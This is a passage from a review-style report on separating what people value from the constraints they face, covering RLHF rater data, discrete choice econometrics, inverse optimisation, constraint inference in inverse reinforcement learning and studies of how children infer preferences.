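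Their solution is to ask raters for their willingness to pay (WTP) for the better answer, and they collected more than 25,000 such judgements. In one test, two chatbots differed on only three questions, so raters could also say which they preferred overall. Training on WTP picked the preferred chatbot in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for training on choices alone. In full-scale training, the WTP method was no better at producing the answers raters preferred (51.6 against 51.1 per cent). It did better when the researchers gave more weight to comparisons with a high WTP (56.7 against 52.8 per cent). It did worse on questions of style.

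WTP is a surprising remedy, since it also depends on how much money people have. Whitfill and Slocum assume that each dollar matters equally to a given rater, and they divide each rater's figures by that rater's standard deviation. If one rater offers half as much as another for everything, the division removes the difference, whether the first rater is short of money or cares half as much. Raters only named sums and never paid them, so their budgets may have had little effect.

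*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes response time as a cheaper measure of preference strength. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the method ranks each rater's choices by speed. It needed only 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match the accuracy of a standard Bradley-Terry model. But the researchers simulated these response times, and real ones also depend on how long the answers are and how tired the rater is.

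### Ties

A rater who thinks two answers are equally good but has to pick one will choose on some other basis. Suppose 35 per cent of raters see no difference between a long answer and a short one, and the rest split evenly. If 70 per cent of the undecided raters pick the long answer because it looks more thorough, it wins 57 per cent of the time and the reward model scores it 0.28 higher, so the model has learned to favour length from people who had no preference.

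The Chatbot Arena website lets visitors declare a tie. Tang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) that 30 to 40 per cent of votes in three of its datasets were ties. The original Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for ties, so the site counts each one as both a win and a loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025). This pulls the two models' scores together, which makes sense if a tie means the models are equally good.

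Tang and colleagues doubt that a tie means two chatbots are equally good. When they ignored ties while updating the scores, their predictions of later votes, including ties, improved by 0.5 to 3 per cent, depending on the rating system. Removing the same number of votes at random made no difference. In a sample of 3,000 votes, ties were 37 per cent more likely on very easy questions, but closely rated models tied hardly more often than others. If two chatbots both know the capital of France, a tie on that question is little evidence of which is better at law.

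In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) reports nearly the opposite, that ties are concentrated among closely matched models. Lee measured closeness by how often one model beat the other directly, while Tang and colleagues compared overall ratings. This difference may explain some of the disagreement.

Ties may affect the size of a reward model's scores more than their order. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, reports that the plain Bradley-Terry formula often gives tied videos clearly different scores, and uses a version that brings those scores closer together. In the simulated puzzles of *RENEW* (2026), however, including or leaving out ties made only a small and inconsistent difference. Because a program judged the answers, the study can't show what happens when undecided people have to choose.

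### Raters who are short of time

Raters also have a time budget. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people each compared ten pairs of chatbot answers for a flat fee of $3. Someone who finished in 15 minutes earned $12 an hour, while someone who took 30 minutes earned $6. To see what participants read, the researchers blurred the text and had them uncover it with the mouse.

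Participants reread text in 54 per cent of comparisons and often skipped the later parts of answers. Those who reread an answer agreed more with other raters, though this doesn't prove that rereading improves judgement. Skipping the end of an answer is reasonable if the beginning is hopeless. But if a serious mistake comes in the last paragraph, a rater who has stopped reading can't penalise it, and the reward model will score the answer as if the mistake were harmless.

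*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) represents a rater's commitment by a single number that plays the role of β. An error in β alone would do little harm, because it leaves the ranking intact. But people are more careless about some things than others, and Xing showed that this can put two answers in the wrong order.

Inattention also increases the amount of data a developer needs. In Xing's model, halving the attention that raters pay to a difference roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. By Lee's figures, if people choose one chatbot over another 56 per cent of the time, a developer needs about 731 votes to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. If hurried raters choose it only 53 per cent of the time, the developer needs about 2,900. With a few hundred votes, the two chatbots would probably look equally good.

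People's quick judgements may also change from day to day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68 per cent of the time, and were least consistent when they had called one answer only slightly better. If every comparison were equally hard, people who pick their favourite 80 per cent of the time would make the same choice twice 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is small, and the study doesn't show whether the second judgement was any more considered than the first.

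*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure rely on superficial features, and that some of their answers reflect no preference, especially when they rate greetings or routine facts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that a rater's condition may change during a session and distort the labels. It proposes a way to check for this but does not measure the harm.

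### Comparisons that cost the rater nothing

A developer could reply that most of the problems this report describes disappear if people compare answers for free. The rater sees both answers and can choose either, so nobody has to guess what was available, and neither choice costs money. Chatbot Arena is close to this ideal. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), anyone can use it for free, and visitors don't learn which models they are comparing until they vote. They can also vote that both answers are bad, a judgment that a forced choice would hide.

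The reply is largely right about money. If the credit service showed its users a short and a long answer side by side for free, 65 per cent would choose the long one, and the reward model would correctly score it 0.61 higher.

Free comparisons can cause the reverse mistake, however. Suppose the service uses the new reward model to decide which answer to give, and still charges 5 credits for a long one. It will give long answers to people who would rather save their credits. In the conjoint surveys, people similarly named an expensive favourite before considering whether they would buy it. The free comparison gives the right value for each answer, but the service also needs an estimate of what a credit is worth to the person asking.

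A rater's own finances can also affect the choice. If someone asks which laptop to buy, one answer might recommend a $400 model and another a $2,000 one. A rater who could never spend $2,000 may find the first answer more helpful, and a richer rater may prefer the second. Both read the answers for free, but their budgets can still influence their ratings, and the reward model is trained on those ratings without any data on the budgets. Reading also takes time, as the mouse-tracking study showed.

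### Measured harm and harm by analogy

Researchers have measured some of these effects directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that combining comparisons made under different instructions changes which answers a reward model favours, and Whitfill and Slocum showed that ignoring how strongly people prefer an answer can lead to choosing the wrong chatbot. Neither experiment tested budget constraints. Freedman and colleagues came closer by testing wrong assumptions about which options people had, but they used simulated people in a grid world.

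The claim that tight budgets distort reward models therefore rests mostly on an analogy with economics. The mathematical part of the analogy is sound, because Bradley-Terry training uses the same kind of choice model as the study of car sales, where leaving out the budget made buyers look more sensitive to price than they were.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Developers who rely on free comparisons avoid most of it. A reward model can also pick up some of the missing context from the question, as when a user explains the choice by asking for "one line, I'm nearly out of credits". The risk is greatest with logs from services that charge by use, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of what a credit is worth to a chatbot's users. The example's figure of 0.5 is invented, and at any value below about 0.35 the users really would prefer short answers.

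## Methods that separate values from constraints

A chatbot service could find out what a credit is worth to its users by changing its prices. When nobody can change the prices, economists and AI researchers have other ways to separate what people want from what they could do. Each method depends on something the observer already knows or assumes.

### Changing the price or the budget

In the credits example, users chose a short answer for 1 credit over a long one for 5 credits 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the service cuts the price of a long answer to 3 credits, and the share choosing short answers falls to about 60 per cent. The developer now has two equations instead of one:

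$$r_S - r_L + 4\lambda = 1.39, \qquad r_S - r_L + 2\lambda = 0.39$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives λ = 0.5, so r_S − r_L is −0.61 and the users prefer long answers.

The calculation assumes that λ stayed the same. But if long answers are cheaper all month, users can buy more with their credits, so each credit matters less to them. If λ falls to 0.4, users will choose short answers about 55 per cent of the time. A developer who treats λ as fixed will estimate λ at 0.6 and conclude that users prefer long answers by 1.01. A surprise discount on a single question avoids this error, because it leaves the rest of the month's budget almost unchanged.

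Giving people a bigger budget shows what they would choose if they were less short of money. An observer could use this method to tell Robert from Ruth, and the researchers in Nairobi offered households loans for the same reason. Researchers should assign the extra money at random. People who pay for an unlimited chatbot plan, for example, probably like long answers more than most, so comparing them with other users would confuse the effects of tastes and budgets. Relaxing one constraint also leaves the others in place, so a user with unlimited credits may still have only a minute to read.

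### Allowing for options the observer can't see

Observers who work from old records can't change anyone's budget, but they can try to account for it. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, first measured the error from ignoring such limits. They simulated 1,000 people who each chose ten times from up to five options, then fitted a noisy-choice model that wrongly assumed everyone could choose from all five. The estimated weight on the options' main feature was 11 per cent too low when 10 per cent of people were missing one option, and 36 per cent too low when half were.

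In the car study, by contrast, ignoring the budget made people look more sensitive to price than they were. The results differ because poorer car buyers could not afford the expensive cars, whereas the simulated people were missing options at random, which made their choices look careless. Letting tastes vary between people did not solve the problem, because the estimates then showed large differences in taste among simulated people who all had the same tastes.

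One remedy, which Charles Manski proposed in 1977, is to estimate how likely each choice set is, along with people's preferences. The probability of choosing option j is then

$$P(j) = \sum_{C} P(C)\,P(j \mid C)$$

where the sum runs over every choice set C that contains j. In the taxi example, commuters took taxis on 36.6 per cent of mornings. If q is the share who can afford one and r is the value of a taxi relative to the bus, then

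$$q \cdot \frac{e^{r}}{1 + e^{r}} = 0.366$$

The true answer is q = 0.5 and r = 1, but q = 1 and r = −0.55 fit equally well. To choose between them, the observer needs something that changes what people can afford without changing how much they like taxis, as payday might. Abaluck and Adams showed in 2017 that price changes can sometimes be enough to separate preferences from constraints. In the usual models, if everyone can choose every option, raising the price of A affects sales of B as much as raising the price of B affects sales of A. When some people lack some options, the two effects differ, and the size of the difference helps to show which people lacked which options.

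The number of possible choice sets doubles with every extra option, so twenty options give more than a million. Researchers therefore have to assume a simple formula for how choice sets arise, and if it is wrong, their estimates of people's preferences will be wrong too.

The other remedy in the survey uses only options that a person has taken at some point. Someone who took the bus on Monday and a taxi on Tuesday could presumably have taken them in the opposite order. Suppose it rained only on Tuesday, and rain adds w to the value of a taxi. The odds of this order over the reverse are e^w, regardless of a taxi's usual value or the commuter's other options. If 73 per cent of commuters who took one of each took the taxi on the wet day, w is about 1. Commuters who can never afford a taxi are left out of the calculation, so they can't distort it.

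This method does not measure how many people could afford a taxi, and it excludes anyone who always makes the same choice. It also fails if the choice set changes from day to day. For example, if it rained on Tuesday and Tuesday was also payday, the observer will attribute to the rain an effect that was partly due to the money.

The method is easy to get wrong. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) explain in a correction to their survey that the original version also compared "bus, then taxi" with taking the bus twice or a taxi twice. This comparison was unfair because a commuter who took the bus twice would never have shown that taxis were available. They then re-estimated people's choices of chocolate bars. Assuming that everyone had considered every bar gave an average price coefficient of −1.74. Using only bars that each person had bought before gave −0.78, and limiting these to the past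 year gave −0.60. The coefficients varied widely from person to person, so the averages are rough. Chocolate is cheap, so people had probably overlooked the other bars rather than been unable to afford them, but the method works the same way in both cases.

*Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) proves that three or more choices from the same hidden set of options can be enough to work out how common each set is and what people choose from it. The set must stay the same across those choices, which is again unlikely when someone's money runs down between paydays.

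### Reporting every value that fits

An observer who can't justify any of these assumptions can report the whole range of values that fit the choices, just as Robert's refusal of option A gave a range for the weight he put on its patients. If the observer knows only that some commuters can't afford taxis, r could be anything above −0.55. If a survey then finds that between 40 and 60 per cent of commuters can afford one, r must be between 0.44 and 2.36. This range is still wide, but all of it is above zero, so the observer can be sure that commuters prefer taxis.

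Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, used this approach to study how much 111,890 American households disliked risk. Each had bought car insurance with one of five deductibles, from $100 to $1,000. The deductible is the part of a repair bill that the customer pays, and insurance with a lower deductible costs more each year, so people who choose low deductibles seem to dislike risk. But the researchers didn't know which deductibles a sales agent had quoted to each household. Some households may also have ruled out low deductibles because they couldn't afford the yearly price, or high ones because they couldn't have found $1,000 after an accident.

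Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that every household had at least three of the five options, but made no assumption about which ones or why. Under that assumption, a person with average risk aversion would pay between $62 and $307, on top of the expected loss of $100, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Two models with exact rules for how choice sets arise gave much more precise estimates, of about $116 and $214. Since these estimates differ by almost $100, their precision came from the rules rather than from the households' behaviour.

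The researchers also calculated that at least 76 per cent of households must have had fewer than five options. Part of the evidence was how many households chose the $200 deductible. Raising the deductible from $200 to $250 cut the yearly price by as much as raising it from $100 to $200, but added only $50 to the bill after an accident, rather than $100. Almost anyone who thought the first increase worthwhile should therefore also have accepted the second. But 15.2 per cent of households chose $200, more than chose $100 and $250 combined.

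These households may never have received a quote for the $250 deductible, or they may have made a mistake. When the researchers allowed for random errors about half as large as the typical price gap between neighbouring deductibles, the range of possible levels of risk aversion widened to include zero.

The method also needs most people to have had at least two options. It can't help with a tenant whom only one landlord would accept. Its main advantage is that it allows any relationship between people's tastes and their choice sets. The approaches in Crawford and colleagues' survey mostly assume there is no link between choice sets and tastes that the observer can't see. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that hidden traits, such as a shortage of cash, may shape both what people want and what they can choose.

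### Working backwards from a whole basket

Inverse optimisation starts from a decision and looks for the goals or limits that would make it the best one available. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews the many methods for doing this. Afriat's inequalities are a version for shoppers buying goods that can be divided into any amount. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (Bodur, Chan and Zhu, 2020) notes that researchers have made much less progress with decisions that come in whole units, although such decisions are very common.

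Suppose a clinic has a grant of $10,000 and spends it on a vaccine fridge and a generator. The other options were an ultrasound scanner and a motorbike. An observer starts with a guess about how much the clinic values each item, then changes the guess only as much as needed to fit the purchase.

| Item | Cost | First guess | After one correction | After two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | $7,000 | 6 | 4.75 | 5.5 |
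| Motorbike | $3,000 | 6 | 4.75 | 4 |
| Fridge (bought) | $5,000 | 2 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Generator (bought) | $5,000 | 5 | 6.25 | 5.5 |

Under the first guess, the best basket the clinic could afford is the scanner and motorbike, worth 12, but it bought the fridge and generator, worth only 7. So the observer adds a rule that the fridge and generator must be worth at least as much as the scanner and motorbike. The fourth column shows the values that obey this rule and are closest to the first guess, measured by the sum of squared changes. The best affordable basket is now the generator and motorbike, worth 11, against 9.5 for the basket the clinic bought. The observer therefore adds a second rule, that the fridge must be worth at least as much as the motorbike. With the values in the last column, no affordable basket is better than the one the clinic bought, so the procedure stops.

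The observer only had to find the best basket for each new set of values, not list every basket in advance. In 2009 Wang published the first algorithm of this kind for whole-unit problems, according to *Gap-gradient methods for solving generalized mixed integer inverse optimization* (2024). Each round can be slow when there are many items, because finding the best basket is a knapsack problem. A later paper also called *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) describes a much faster calculation, but it guarantees that the observed basket will be the best one only if the observer also adds rules like these.

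The final values depend heavily on the observer's first guess, because they are only the values closest to that guess that fit. They also depend on the observer knowing what the clinic was free to buy. If a donor had reserved half of the grant for a fridge, both rules would be wrong. The clinic would only have chosen a generator over a motorbike, and its purchase would be no evidence of how much it values the fridge.

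In another version, the observer allows that the clinic may have chosen badly, and looks for values that make its basket as close to the best as possible. The observer then has to rule out values of zero for every item, because they would make every basket equally good.

### Learning what is forbidden

An observer who already knows what someone wants can use the same reasoning to infer the constraint. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) applies the noisy-choice model to whole routes. Forbidding a route removes it from the sum in the model's denominator, which makes the remaining routes more likely. The method therefore looks for attractive routes that nobody took. Suppose walking to work through a park is worth 2 more to a man than walking along the road, so the model predicts that he will choose the park on 88 per cent of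 mornings. The chance that he takes the road ten mornings in a row is about 6 in 10 billion if the park is open, and 1 if it is shut.

By this reasoning, the best explanation would always be that everything people didn't do was forbidden. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when another would barely improve the fit. On a simulated grid of 81 squares, the method found most of the true constraints from 100 routes. It missed a ban on one diagonal move because that move led away from the goal, so hardly anyone would have made it even if it were allowed. Similarly, an observer can't tell whether someone who doesn't want a yacht could afford one.

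The researchers then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method correctly found the obstacle, but also marked three free squares as forbidden. The researchers had to give it the volunteers' goal in advance, which they had learned by recording people in the same space without the obstacle. The method therefore depended on data from people with and without the constraint. It also can't learn a constraint that anyone breaks, so if a single volunteer had stepped across the obstacle, the method would have missed part of it.

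Most later work also treats the reward as known. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same behaviour, so researchers usually fix the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour that the reward does not. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how they find this set by penalising each extra constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also assumes a known reward, but includes a version that learns one constraint from several tasks.

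Fixing the reward seriously limits what a method can reveal about people's values. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) infers both people's different preferences and the constraints they share. If people who want different things all avoid the same place, it is more likely that they can't go there. But the method still marks some places as forbidden only because nobody visited them, and it could mistake a shared dislike for a constraint.

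*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a way to choose where a demonstration should start and finish so that it reveals as much as possible about an unknown constraint. For the man who walks to work, this might mean asking him to walk from one gate of the park to the opposite one.

### Forbidden or only disliked

Suppose instead that the park is open, but the man is afraid of the dogs there, which lowers its value to him by 10. The park is now worth 8 less than the road, so he takes the road on 99.97 per cent of mornings. The chance that he takes it ten mornings in a row is 99.7 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if the park is shut. Even if he never used the park, an observer would have to watch for about 9,000 mornings, or more than 24 years, before a locked gate became 20 times as good an explanation as a fear of dogs.

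Changing the stakes would be much quicker. With a prize worth 12 for walking through the park, he would walk through it 98 per cent of the time if he only disliked the park, and never if the gate was locked.

A loan is a better test for a shortage of money than a discount. Lending the taxi fare mainly helps a person who can't afford a taxi, while a large enough discount will persuade both that person and someone who dislikes taxis to take one.

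While the man keeps walking to the same office, it doesn't matter which explanation an assistant believes. It matters when he goes on holiday, because a fear of dogs would still affect him there and the locked gate would not. An assistant that wrongly attributes his route to fear will steer him away from parks he would enjoy, while one that wrongly attributes it to the gate will send him past dogs.

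*ILCL* (2025) reports tests of learned constraints in 18 new environments across three tasks, measuring how often the resulting behaviour breaks the true constraint. These are good tests of safety, but they can't show that a method has separated constraints from dislikes, because a system that had learned a very strong dislike of the forbidden actions would also avoid them.

### How adults and children do it

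People routinely infer what others value from the choices they make. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked participants to rank 47 choices made by other people by how strongly each suggested a preference for a particular item. The rankings agreed with the predictions of a model that, much like inverse reinforcement learning, assumes a rule for how people decide and works back from their choices to their preferences. Such a model takes into account what a person turned down. Someone who gives up four other sweets to get one toffee probably likes toffee a lot, while someone who takes a bag of four sweets and a toffee over an empty bag may not care about the toffee at all.

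Even young children take some account of what a person could have done when they infer preferences. *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (Pesowski, Denison and Friedman, 2016) reports three experiments with stories in which a character took a worse toy instead of a better one. Three- and four-year-olds were more likely to think the character preferred the worse toy when the character took it than when the character took neither. They did not draw this conclusion when something had constrained the character's action.

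Constraints are harder to notice when everyone faces them. *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices* describes an experiment with 133 children aged 5 to 12. Some first saw people who could choose freely, while others saw only people whose choices were constrained. The first group was less likely to assume that a constrained person preferred what they took. The effect was stronger in older children and when the other option was hard to reach rather than missing. An observer who studies only poor households, or only hospitals with similar budgets, lacks the comparison that helped these children.

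Expectations can also lead people to overlook constraints. In *Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice*, most of the 246 children, aged 5 to 10, took a choice that fitted a stereotype as a sign of what the person liked, even when there was no alternative, such as when a girl played with a doll because she had nothing else to play with. Adults who already believe that poor families care little about the future may likewise take a family's not buying an efficient stove as a sign of its values, even if the family couldn't afford one.

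### When the chooser may be irrational

So far, the observer has assumed that people usually choose what they prefer from the options available to them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the observer can still infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. A pair of p and R explains the person's behaviour if p(R) matches it. Several such pairs explain Robert's purchases.

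| What Robert wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To save as many lives as possible | He finds the best basket he can afford |
| To save as few lives as possible | He always does the worst thing by his own standards |
| Nothing | He follows fixed habits that have nothing to do with his goals |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what he does | He takes whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

All four predict the same purchases, so an observer cannot tell them apart by collecting more records. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, which for Robert would include every possible budget. The observer can compare years with different budgets to show that Robert is not Ruth, but only by assuming that he buys what he wants.

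When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Robert's behaviour. The explanations in the last two rows of the table contain little else, so their programs are close to the shortest possible. The program for the second row needs only a few more instructions than the program for the first, to reverse both the goal and the way of choosing. Preferring the simplest explanation therefore doesn't help us distinguish a devoted administrator from a murderous one who fails at everything.

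These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, because any explanation can be the shortest in a suitably odd one. The researchers also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a real person would be much longer than the empty ones, because it would have to describe every bias in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

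Despite this result, people infer each other's values every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Some of these are easy to accept, such as the assumption that people usually do better than chance by their own standards. If that is true, Robert does not want his patients to die. Smaller errors are harder to rule out, because two observers who agree that Robert means well can still disagree about whether a particular purchase was a mistake.

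Knowing how a person reached a decision can also help. In one of the researchers' examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds very strong cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice stays in the hand. She may want to win his money and think her cards are probably good enough, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, because of his confidence, that his cards are better. She makes the same move either way, but someone who could see whether she was thinking about her cards or Bob's manner would know which goal she had. For a computer program, this might mean reading the code, though the reader would still have to know what each part represents.

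### Asking people

Asking Alice would be simpler, and might also work for budgets. Crawford and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes ask survey respondents which options they considered, or ask them to rank several. Answers about constraints are easier to check than answers about values, because no document shows how much a family wanted a $40 stove, while its bank statement can show whether it could have raised the money.

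Answers are also a kind of behaviour, so an observer needs assumptions to interpret them. Someone may exaggerate their poverty to get a discount, or say they couldn't afford something to avoid admitting that they disliked it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Honest answers can mislead too, as they did with the widows near Calcutta who rarely complained about their health.

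Still, assuming that people mostly try to tell the truth is much weaker than assuming that they could have chosen any option in a catalogue. An observer could ask Robert what he would do with money left over at the end of the year, then check his answer the next time his budget grew.
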